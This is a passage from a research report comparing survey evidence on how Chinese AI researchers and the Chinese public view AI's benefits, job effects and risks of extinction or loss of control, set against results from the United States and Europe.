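Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of Chinese AI researchers' views on catastrophic risk. Several international surveys include some Chinese researchers but combine their answers about risk with everyone else's. A 2021 Chinese survey asked directly about existential risk, but it relied on volunteers, most of whom did not work in AI.

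### When researchers expect human-level AI

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, held in May and June 2016. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied.

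In a 2016 survey, AI researchers forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 45 years. For respondents who took their first degree in Asia, the figure was 30 years, compared with 74 for those who took it in North America. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years (2044) and 76 years (2092).

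This is the best-known finding about Chinese AI researchers in any international survey, but it describes a small and unusual group. Grace and colleagues assigned people to countries by where they had been undergraduates, so a Tsinghua graduate working in California would have counted as Chinese. They note that many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad. About 30 per cent of respondents, just over 100 people, had studied somewhere in Asia, so the Chinese group must have been smaller.

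The size of the gap also depends on the question. Asian and North American respondents both expected machines to be able to drive trucks in about ten years, but for shop assistants the Asian estimate was ten years and the North American estimate was twenty. Asian respondents thought it would take 109 years to automate the job of an AI researcher. This is hard to reconcile with their estimate of 30 years for high-level machine intelligence, since machines that can do every task can also do AI research. The paper is therefore better evidence for the direction of the gap, with Chinese-educated researchers expecting advanced AI sooner, than for its size of 48 years.

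AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. The table combines respondent numbers from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* with published results. The dates are when respondents thought the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50 per cent.

| Round | Respondents | Expected date | Median chance of extinction or a similar disaster |
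|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

By the end of 2024, respondents as a whole expected high-level machine intelligence at about the date the Chinese-educated group had given in 2016. Chinese researchers may have brought their own estimates forward too, so the gap may not have closed.

Expecting high-level machine intelligence early is also weak evidence of fearing it. In 2016, respondents assigned probabilities to five possible long-run outcomes of such machines. The median probability was 20 per cent for an "extremely good" outcome and 5 per cent for an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction. Grace and colleagues did not split these answers by region, so their paper does not show whether Chinese-educated researchers were afraid.

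### What a median of 5 per cent means

Later rounds asked about extinction more directly. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents estimated how likely it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

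A median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so at least half of the respondents said 5 per cent or less and at least half said 5 per cent or more. A median of 5 per cent does not mean that 5 per cent of researchers expect extinction. If five people answered 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent, the median would be 5 and the mean 16.2, because the one very high answer raises the mean but not the median. The real answers were similarly spread out. The middle half covered a range of 19 percentage points, so a quarter of respondents gave a probability of at least 19 per cent.

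Headlines about a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity described the question too narrowly, because it also covered a permanent loss of power.

AI Impacts carried out the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question doubled to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10 per cent.

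None of these figures can be compared with a Chinese one, because the published table of extinction estimates for 2022 and 2023 combines all respondents, and Portfolio gives no results by country for 2024. The 5 and 10 per cent medians describe researchers who publish at international venues, some of them Chinese, and the published results don't support attributing them to "Chinese researchers" or "Western researchers".

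### Do the questions invite alarm?

Critics say that the survey creates the fear it reports. Scientific American titled its article on the survey *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that a single number hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

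Grace replied in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, that people had underrated the survey's robustness because of various misunderstandings. She conceded that her team's description of the 2022 round had been too brief. The 2016 paper describes some of the precautions. The invitation did not mention the survey's content or aims, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would have no special reason to accept. The survey took 12 minutes, was confidential and offered payment. The team also looked up the backgrounds of about 400 researchers who had not replied, and found that they differed little from respondents in seniority or country of origin.

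These precautions deal with who answers the survey, but the critics also worry that the questions influence the answers, and the survey's results partly support them. In 2023 some respondents got a version of the question about humans' inability to control advanced AI systems causing extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for AI advances in general. But a disaster caused by uncontrollable AI is only one of the disasters that AI advances could cause, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made people think of a vivid story and raise their estimate.

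But leading questions can't explain the whole result. The 2016 question listed five outcomes, two of them good, and mentioned extinction only as an example of the worst. The median probability given to that worst outcome was also 5 per cent. The figure is imprecise, but many researchers evidently think the chance of disaster is well above zero.

Who chooses to answer may matter even more than the wording. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a close variant of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, but the example shows how far a self-selected group, such as people who attend an event on AI risk, can differ from a broader sample.

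AI Impacts chose its sample much more carefully, but about nine in ten of the people it invited in 2024 did not take part. Across the three versions of the question, 51 per cent of those who answered put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. That group was only about 4 per cent of the people invited. Many of those who didn't answer probably agreed with them, but the survey can't show how many. Portfolio adds that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. This matters for China too, because a survey of conference authors would be a poor way to check Alvin Wang Graylin's impression, formed in conversations, that leading Chinese laboratories rarely discuss loss of control.

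### CLAI's survey on "strong AI"

The most direct Chinese evidence comes from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI), a Beijing research organisation founded by Zeng Yi, the scientist who warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) asked about AI that equals people in all respects or surpasses them. They published the results in March 2023 but collected the answers between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

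Anyone could fill in the questionnaire online, and the team shared the link through the messaging app WeChat. The survey has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the link. The team collected 1,032 valid responses, mainly from young and middle-aged people. About 29 per cent of respondents, or roughly 300 people, were AI scholars and developers. The rest were other scientists, a few scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and people in other professions.

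More than 76 per cent of the AI scholars and developers thought strong AI was achievable. Among all participants, 68 per cent said it would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77 per cent said people should develop it anyway. Many participants must therefore have held both opinions. The overlap was at least 45 per cent if everyone answered both questions, but participants could skip questions, so the exact figure is uncertain.

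These answers can be consistent. The survey asked whether strong AI posed a risk, not how big the risk was, so a person who put it at 1 per cent could honestly say yes. The 68 per cent therefore does not show that Chinese respondents were more worried than the researchers whose median estimate was 5 per cent. People could also think the risk was serious but manageable, and about 69 per cent of participants said strong AI could live in harmony with humans.

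People outside AI were more likely than those in the field to see an existential risk. But in a separate group of 63 participants with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies, 72 per cent saw one, slightly above the average. The team had invited this group through those bodies. Some of them feared that strong AI would compete with humans for resources or develop in ways nobody could restrain. Concern about existential risk in China therefore extended beyond the few scientists who warn about it in speeches. However, 63 people are too few to represent China's senior computer scientists, and a survey from Zeng's organisation may have attracted people who shared his interests.

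The survey's most popular date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Its summary states that around 90 per cent of participants believe strong AI is more promising "after 2120", which is easy to misread as a forecast for the next century. That figure (89.08 per cent of all participants and 87.88 per cent of those in AI) is the total for every date on offer. Since "after 2120" has no end date, the total is the share of participants who expected strong AI at any time.

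The answers about dates may overstate how many respondents expect strong AI. Nearly a quarter of the AI scholars and developers did not say that strong AI was achievable, but only about 12 per cent gave no date for it. Some may have chosen "after 2120" to mean "never".

Zeng and Sun concluded that Chinese scholars might expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign ones. They compared their 90 per cent figure, which has no date, with dates of 2109 and 2118 from Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). But Walsh asked about computers that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than strong AI that matches or surpasses people at everything. The comparison therefore doesn't outweigh the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which all respondents answered the same question and Chinese-educated researchers expected advanced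 AI earlier.

### A top worry is not a probability

In March 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey that seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. They asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use, misinformation and job losses.

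The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a widely used preprint site since 2020, and sent invitations to about 99,500 of them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, with a response rate of 7.6 per cent, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,765 people who named the country they worked in, about 300 (8 per cent) said China. Where someone works is a better measure of Chinese opinion than where they took their first degree, but the questionnaire was only in English. O'Donovan and colleagues compare answers by gender and type of employer, among other things, but report no results for China.

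A breakdown of the open question by country would not have been much help anyway, because only about ten Chinese researchers would have named existential risk if they had answered like everyone else. Even with a perfectly random sample of 300, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.4 per cent.

The 3 per cent is the share of researchers who named extinction as a top worry, while the 5 per cent is the median estimate of its probability. Every researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still not name it as a top worry, if they all thought that misinformation was certain and already doing harm. A researcher who put the chance at only 1 per cent might name extinction first, because nothing else would be as bad.

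In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread was cause for substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Only 46 per cent said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment from AI at 10 per cent.

The 3.4 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They put "alignment and control" (4 per cent), "advanced AI" (2 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1 per cent) in separate categories, although some of those answers concern the same danger. Adding these categories to the 3.4 per cent would give about 10 per cent, or somewhat less if any answers fell into two categories. Malicious use could include a terrorist using AI to make a virus, which would be a catastrophic risk but perhaps not an existential one. O'Donovan and colleagues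 are right that most researchers worry mainly about how people will use AI. Their survey is weaker evidence that researchers think catastrophe is implausible, because they didn't ask whether it was plausible.

They also found that researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of those who did not). These researchers were also much more likely to say that AI should develop as quickly as possible. If Chinese researchers still expect human-level AI earlier than Americans do, they could well be both more worried about these risks and more eager for rapid development.

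### What is missing, and what can be inferred

Recent studies add little evidence about the views of researchers in China. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. All the companies and universities they name are American or British, though Zheng Nanning had given the same warning in Shanghai a few weeks before the interviews. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, which gives no figures for China.

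*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, lists the major expert surveys, none of which is specific to China. The 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation, probably includes some future AI researchers but doesn't cover working ones.

O'Donovan and colleagues could partly fill this gap with little extra work, because they already know which of their respondents work in China. About 300 answers are too few to measure rare opinions, but enough to show large differences on common ones, such as whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. A proper survey would need a questionnaire in Chinese and a sample that included company engineers and people who publish only in Chinese. It should also measure how familiar respondents are with the arguments about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on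 Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If researchers in China worry little, they may therefore have considered the arguments and rejected them, or they may rarely have encountered them. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people read about what frightens them.

Without such a survey, nobody can say whether the Chinese scientists who warn of catastrophe represent the views of a tenth of their profession or most of it. CLAI's results make it unlikely that they are alone but can't show how strongly others agree.

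In Britain and the United States, the typical AI researcher is more hopeful about AI than the typical citizen. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9 per cent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28 per cent of the British public in an earlier poll. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. Eminent Chinese scientists sound much gloomier than the Chinese public, but if Chinese researchers resemble their foreign colleagues, most of them are probably hopeful too. The contrast would then come partly from comparing the most outspoken scientists with average citizens.

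## How does the Chinese public weigh AI's benefits and risks compared with other publics?

The Chinese public is more positive about AI than the American public on most questions, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what pollsters ask, and sometimes there is none. In October 2025, 87 per cent of people in China and 32 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI, according to *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a poll by the American public relations firm Edelman. But when the financial information company S&P Global (2026) asked internet users whether AI might replace their jobs, about half in each country agreed.

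### Benefits against drawbacks

Ipsos, a French polling company, comes closest to asking people to weigh AI's benefits against its risks by asking whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Its *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022) surveyed 19,504 adults online in 28 countries in November and December 2021. In China 78 per cent agreed, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. Adgully's *AI has more benefits than drawbacks believe 71% urban Indians*, an article on the same survey, names China and Saudi Arabia as the most positive countries and reports that 71 per cent agreed in India, compared with a country average of 52 per cent.

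Ipsos asked the question again in March and April 2025, this time of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. The Chinese results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics. Agreement in China had risen by nine points since the 2022 report, which puts it at about 87 per cent. In *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems*, Qian cites the same collection for an American figure of under 45 per cent. Agreement rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain, but all three remained less positive than parts of Asia and Latin America.

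The answers say little about catastrophic risk, since someone who feared a disaster but thought it unlikely could still agree with the statement.

Citing both Ipsos and Stanford HAI's AI Index as evidence of Chinese optimism may count one survey twice, because the index mostly gathers other organisations' polls. Its figures on benefits, excitement and nervousness come from Ipsos. Its finding that more than 80 per cent of Chinese employees regularly use AI at work comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Its comparison of American experts with the American public comes from the Pew Research Center, which did not survey people in China for that comparison. Stanford HAI adds that Ipsos supplied the 2025 data for China directly and may not have included them in its own published reports, which would make them harder for outsiders to check.

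Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), a short feature published in September by China's state news agency, refers to a recent survey in which 69 per cent of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Xinhua does not name the pollster or give the sample, the date or the exact question, so the figure can't be compared with Ipsos's 87 per cent for 2025 to measure a trend. The lower figure could reflect a loss of confidence, but it could also result from a less urban sample, an extra answer such as "about equal", or the word "risks" in place of "drawbacks".

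### Trust and use

Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. It asked them to rate their trust in AI on a nine-point scale and counted six or higher, meaning any rating above the midpoint, as trust. In China, 87 per cent of respondents trusted AI, compared with 67 per cent in Brazil, 39 per cent in Germany, 36 per cent in Britain and 32 per cent in the United States. Fewer than 100 Chinese respondents chose one of the bottom four points, too few for Edelman to analyse separately.

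In the same poll, Edelman asked how people felt about the growing use of AI. It counted those who answered "enthusiastic" or "passionate" as embracing AI, and those who answered "resistant" or "hesitant" as rejecting it. The other option was "comfortable". In China, 54 per cent embraced AI and 10 per cent rejected it, compared with 17 per cent and 49 per cent in the United States. Counting hesitant people as rejecting AI exaggerates the hostility in Western countries, but it doesn't affect the share who were enthusiastic or passionate, which was about three times as high in China as in the United States.

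In China, 87 per cent of respondents trusted AI but only 54 per cent embraced it, so at least 33 per cent trusted AI without being enthusiastic about it. Trust also doesn't fully explain the difference in enthusiasm between China and the United States, since only 43 per cent of the Americans who trusted AI embraced it, compared with 54 per cent of all Chinese respondents.

The survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published in 2025, was much larger, covering 48,340 people in 47 countries. It was also conducted online, and it asked employees about using AI at work. Trust meant being willing to rely on an AI system's output and to give the system the information it needs. Qian, who credits the study to the University of Queensland, reports that 73 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted AI in this sense and that 88 per cent intentionally used it at work. In the United States, each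 figure was about half. In most North American and European countries, according to Stanford HAI, trust was between 40 and 48 per cent.

Edelman found lower use in China than the Melbourne survey did. Sixty per cent of Chinese employees told Edelman that they used AI in their jobs at least weekly, compared with 37 per cent of Americans. The Melbourne figure of nine in ten is higher at least partly because it includes people who use AI only semi-regularly, so both figures could be accurate. Both surveys show much higher use among Chinese employees than American ones.

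Online panels overrepresent urban and educated people, which probably raises the Chinese figures in every poll here. Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries in the Melbourne study remained after controlling for age and education. An excess of young graduates is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Do people in China worry about jobs?

In a 2026 University College London (UCL) survey in China, under 10 per cent of respondents worried that AI would lead to fewer jobs, far below the levels found in the West. In Britain, seven in ten people are worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten think it will eliminate more jobs than it creates, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 64 per cent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the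 next 20 years. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, based on a June 2026 survey, reports that Americans' worry about job losses has been rising.

Other surveys cast doubt on the finding that nine in ten Chinese people think their jobs are safe. About half of the Chinese internet users in S&P Global's survey agreed that AI might replace their jobs, although the company describes this fear as less intense among young adults in China than in India. The American bank Citi, in research on China's economy, reports that most respondents expected AI to replace many jobs but were more divided about the security of their own. Citi estimated that AI could affect about 31 per cent of jobs in China and put about 9.6 per cent at risk of displacement, but found little sign that this had happened yet.

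The surveys may be consistent, because people can expect something without worrying about it. A bookkeeper in Wuhan, for example, may expect software to do most of her work within five years, but also expect to find a better job or see no use in worrying. She would agree with S&P Global's statement but would not say she was worried in UCL's survey.

Edelman's poll also suggests that people in China are concerned about AI's effect on employment. Respondents had to predict whether most people's careers and working lives would improve or suffer because of generative AI. In China 71 per cent chose improvement, so about 29 per cent expected most people to suffer. Sixty-nine per cent of Chinese employees said they would be more enthusiastic about AI if they were sure their employer was using it mainly to raise productivity and not to cut jobs, compared with 59 per cent of American employees. The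 same share of Chinese respondents said an income safety net for people who lost their jobs to AI would make them more enthusiastic.

Even so, Chinese respondents were much less worried that generative AI would leave people like them behind. Only 26 per cent thought it would, compared with 54 per cent in the United States and 58 per cent in Britain. Among the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents the figure was 36 per cent, still lower than the 47 per cent among the richest quarter of Americans. This suggests that even if the national Chinese figure is too low because the sample had too many well-off people, adding more poor respondents would not close the gap, at least if they resembled the poor people who did answer.

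### Why the surveys give different answers

The table collects the main results, in percentages unless otherwise noted. Readers can compare countries within a row, but a gap between two rows may only reflect differences in the questions asked.

| Survey | Answer | China | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, November–December 2021 | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 78 | 35 | India 71 |
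| Ipsos, March–April 2025, in Stanford HAI | The same | about 87 | under 45 | Since the 2022 report: Germany up 12 points, France up 10, Britain up 5 |
| Ipsos, 2026 | AI products are exciting | 83 | 33 | – |
| Melbourne and KPMG, published 2025 | Willing to trust AI at work | 73 | about 50 | 40–48 in most of Europe |
| Melbourne and KPMG, published 2025 | Use AI at work | 88 | about 50 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and United Arab Emirates over 80 |
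| Edelman, October 2025 | Trust AI | 87 | 32 | Brazil 67, Germany 39, Britain 36 |
| Edelman, October 2025 | Embrace the growing use of AI | 54 | 17 | Brazil 35, Britain 18, Germany 16 |
| Edelman, October 2025 | People like me will be left behind | 26 | 54 | Brazil 32, Germany 49, Britain 58 |
| S&P Global, published 2026 | AI might replace my job | about 50 | about 50 | India and South Korea about 67 |
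| UCL, 2026 | Worried about fewer jobs | under 10 | not surveyed | – |

Trust, excitement, nervousness and a belief in net benefit are separate attitudes. A translator might trust a chatbot to produce a good first draft, be excited by how much faster she works, be nervous that her clients may need her less, and still think that society gains more than it loses. A pollster could accurately record her as optimistic or anxious, depending on the question.

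The Ipsos results imply that many people have mixed feelings of this kind. In 2025, 53 per cent of respondents in the average country were excited by AI products and 52 per cent were nervous about them, so at least 5 per cent must have been both, and the true share was probably much higher. In China, excitement was among the highest anywhere and nervousness was below 50 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. The overlap there could still be large. Ipsos's 2026 survey found that 83 per cent of people in China were excited. If, hypothetically, 40 per cent were nervous, at least 23 per cent would have to be both.

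Nervousness and excitement about AI can rise together. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness in India rose by 14 points, more than in any other country Ipsos surveyed, while excitement rose by two points.

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Ipsos asks about each feeling separately, so someone who is very excited but slightly more concerned counts as excited in an Ipsos survey and as concerned in a Pew one. Comparing Ipsos's figure for excitement in China with Pew's figure for concern in the US would therefore make the two publics look further apart than they are.

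In Edelman's poll, 85 per cent of Chinese respondents who trusted AI agreed that "generative AI is being forced upon me whether I want it or not", compared with 48 per cent of those who trusted it in the United States and 45 per cent in Britain. Since 87 per cent of the Chinese sample trusted AI, about three-quarters of all Chinese respondents (0.85 × 87 ≈ 74 per cent) both trusted AI and felt that it was being forced on them. Edelman draws attention to Westerners who distrust AI and feel that it is being imposed on them, but this feeling is more common among Chinese people who trust AI.

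People may well trust something they also regard as unavoidable, such as the electricity grid. This result would fit Qian's argument that earlier economic upheavals taught Chinese people to adapt to disruption they could not stop. However, some respondents may have agreed with whatever statement they read. Sixty-two per cent in China also said they would be more enthusiastic about AI if they stopped seeing so many media stories about AI "nightmare scenarios", the highest share of the five countries. This may mean very little, because each item on the list of possible encouragements drew a similar response in China, between 62 and 73 per cent. It could also mean that frightening stories reach and affect many Chinese people.

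Edelman's paired predictions help to separate optimism from a habit of agreeing, because respondents had to choose one of two opposite outcomes and could not agree with both. Chinese respondents still chose the hopeful one far more often than Americans:

| Hopeful prediction about generative AI | China | Brazil | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help solve climate and energy problems | 76 | 76 | 53 | 53 | 50 |
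| Improve most people's working lives | 71 | 62 | 51 | 42 | 40 |
| Improve mental health | 74 | 58 | 42 | 42 | 39 |
| Reduce social and political divisions | 74 | 53 | 38 | 35 | 34 |
| Lift people out of poverty | 73 | 57 | 37 | 33 | 33 |

On these questions, China's lead over the United States ranges from 26 to 40 points, compared with 55 points for trust. A tendency to agree may therefore inflate some of the differences between the two countries, but it can't explain all of them. But the paired predictions offer no middle answer, so people who expected little change, or had no opinion, had to choose one of the two predictions.

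Chinese and American respondents also give different reasons for not using AI. Among Chinese respondents who used it less than once a month, 28 per cent worried about data protection, but only 5 per cent distrusted the technology. Among comparable Americans, 44 per cent worried about data protection and 43 per cent distrusted the technology. Light users in China seem more worried about their data than about AI itself.

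### Has the gap with the United States widened?

The first and most recent Ipsos results measure different attitudes, so comparing them does not show whether opinion has changed. China led the United States by 43 points on belief in AI's net benefit in the 2022 report, and by 50 points on excitement about AI in 2026.

Ipsos's question on benefits and drawbacks gives a better comparison because its wording was the same both times. The share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 78 per cent in the 2022 report to about 87 per cent by spring 2025. The American figure was then under 45 per cent, so the gap was at least about 42 points, compared with 43 in the 2022 report. If the American figure was only just below 45, the gap had hardly changed. The question will become less useful for measuring Chinese opinion because a share of 87 per cent has little room to rise.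 Further growth in optimism elsewhere would tend to narrow the gap, even if Chinese people became more strongly convinced of AI's benefits.

Trust gives a different result. Edelman compared its October 2025 figures with those from November 2023. Working back from the changes it published gives the following gaps between China and each of the other countries:

| Country | Trust in November 2023 | Trust in October 2025 | China's lead in 2023 | China's lead in 2025 |
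|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78 | 87 | – | – |
| United States | 30 | 32 | 48 points | 55 points |
| Germany | 33 | 39 | 45 points | 48 points |
| Britain | 26 | 36 | 52 points | 51 points |
| Brazil | 53 | 67 | 25 points | 20 points |

China's lead in trust over the United States grew by seven points, mainly because trust rose in China and hardly changed in the United States. If both polls had used random samples of 1,000 people in each country, the margin of error on that increase would be about five points either way, so the lead probably did grow, but perhaps only slightly. China's lead over Britain barely changed, because trust rose by about the same amount in both countries, and its lead over Brazil shrank.

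Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector*, published in August 2025, gives an intermediate result of 72 per cent trust in China and 32 per cent in the United States. If Edelman used the same question each time, Chinese trust fell by six points and then rose by fifteen, while China's lead over the United States went from 48 points to 40 and then to 55. The fifteen-point rise is too large to be chance in samples of this size, so either many people in China changed their minds quickly or the surveys reached somewhat different groups. The three results are too uneven to establish a steady trend.

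In surveys that repeated the same questions, the gap between China and the United States seems to have widened on trust since 2023 and showed little detectable change on net benefit between the 2022 report and 2025. Pew Research Center finds that Americans have continued to grow more concerned since then. That would widen the gap if Chinese opinion had stayed the same, but Pew's survey covers only the United States.

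### Which countries resemble China?

Several Southeast Asian publics share China's optimism about AI. In Ipsos figures reported by Stanford HAI, more than 80 per cent of people in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. People in Indonesia and China reported similarly high excitement about AI and similarly limited nervousness. People in Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were also relatively hopeful about AI's effect on their own jobs and the job market.

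China was one of five countries in the Melbourne study where more than 80 per cent of employees regularly used AI at work, along with India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nigeria's figure is probably too high, because the sample was much more urban and educated than the country's population. These countries have very different governments, and some are far richer than others. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are wealthy, so it is hard to attribute optimism about AI simply to a country being poor and hoping to catch up.

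How closely other countries resemble China depends on the question. India is close to China in enthusiasm for AI, but Indians worry more about work. Two-thirds of Indian internet users surveyed by S&P Global said AI might replace their jobs. The proportion was the same in South Korea, one of China's rich neighbours, and lower in the United States. Brazilians trust AI much more than Americans do, but only 35 per cent embrace its growing use, about halfway between the American and Chinese figures.

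Trust in AI also varies within Western countries, especially by age. Edelman found that 59 per cent of British people aged 18 to 34 trusted AI, compared with 18 per cent of those aged 55 and over. The figures were 53 and 29 per cent in Germany, and 40 and 23 per cent in the United States. In China, trust barely differed by age, at 88 per cent in the youngest group and 86 per cent in the oldest. The gap between China and Britain was therefore 29 points in the youngest group and 68 points in the oldest.

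## Do people in China think AI could end humanity or escape control?

People in China are generally optimistic about AI, but few polls have asked them specifically about extinction or loss of control, and the results look contradictory. In March 2024, 63 per cent of respondents to a Chinese news outlet's poll agreed that AI might lead to a loss of control. The next month, only 17 per cent of students at two elite universities agreed that AI could threaten the human race. In early 2026, Chinese internet users on average leaned towards agreeing that uncontrolled AI could threaten humanity's survival, though less firmly than Americans did.

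### Nine countries in 2026

The best recent comparison comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a nine-country survey about AI in war that also covered AI's wider risks and benefits. Ipsos questioned 1,000 adults in each country through its online panels between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), so an average above 4 means people leaned towards agreeing.

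| Country | Unchecked AI could pose existential threats to humanity | As AI takes over decisions, we risk losing control over our lives | AI will help humanity deal with existential threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 4.85 | 5.12 | 4.50 |
| China | 4.89 | 4.20 | 5.14 |
| Germany | 5.03 | 5.05 | 4.15 |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | 5.11 | 5.03 |
| Spain | 5.40 | 5.19 | 4.73 |
| Finland | 5.54 | 4.74 | 4.13 |
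| United States | 5.59 | 5.27 | 4.44 |
| Britain | 5.60 | 5.34 | 4.24 |
| France | 5.65 | 5.31 | 4.12 |

On existential threats, the Chinese average was 0.7 points below the American and British averages. But it was level with Italy's, and the gap with Germany was small enough to be chance. The German average is probably too low for a fair comparison, because the German version stated that uncontrolled AI "will" pose a threat, while the English version used "could". Taiwan's version was also in Chinese and also mentioned a threat to human survival, but its average was higher than the mainland's, at 5.33, so wording is unlikely to explain the lower mainland average.

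Jungherr and colleagues published averages, not the share of people who agreed, but the averages can be used to calculate a minimum share. The share is smallest if everyone who agreed chose 7 and everyone else chose 4, the highest answer short of agreeing. Even then, about 30 per cent of people in China must have agreed to produce the average of 4.89 (4 + 3 × 0.30 = 4.9). The true share was probably well above that, since many people who agree with a statement choose 5 or 6. The same calculation gives a minimum of 53 per cent for the United States.

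People can agree with this statement without being afraid, because it concerns "unchecked" development, or "uncontrolled" development in the Chinese version. A respondent in Nanjing who trusts the government to keep AI under control could agree and have no particular reason to worry, while an American with less faith in regulators could give the same answer and be much more alarmed.

China was also the only one of the nine countries where people agreed more strongly that AI would help humanity deal with existential threats than that it could pose them. Chinese respondents' answers varied more on each of the four risks in the questionnaire than on any of the four benefits. In the United States, respondents were more divided about the benefits. Most people in China therefore seem to accept the benefits, while a sizeable group seems to take the dangers seriously.

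The Chinese average for the statement about losing control over "our lives" was barely above the midpoint and by far the lowest of the nine averages. The statement is about passive loss of control, so it doesn't measure whether people expect an AI system to resist being switched off.

In the study's questions about weapons, Chinese respondents agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control (5.49), but less strongly than people in any other country. The American average was 6.05. Chinese respondents also found a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention more appropriate than Americans did (4.98 against 4.31), but they rated it lowest of the six military uses, as people did in every other country.

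Across the nine countries, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that some people may think their country needs a dangerous technology if its rivals are developing it. Worry about AI therefore doesn't reliably indicate that someone wants less of it.

### The Tsinghua and Peking University survey

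The most detailed Chinese survey on extreme risk is older and covers a much narrower group. Between 18 and 20 April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students, split about evenly between Tsinghua and Peking universities. They chose these universities because many graduates will have influence in China and both have prominent AI programmes.

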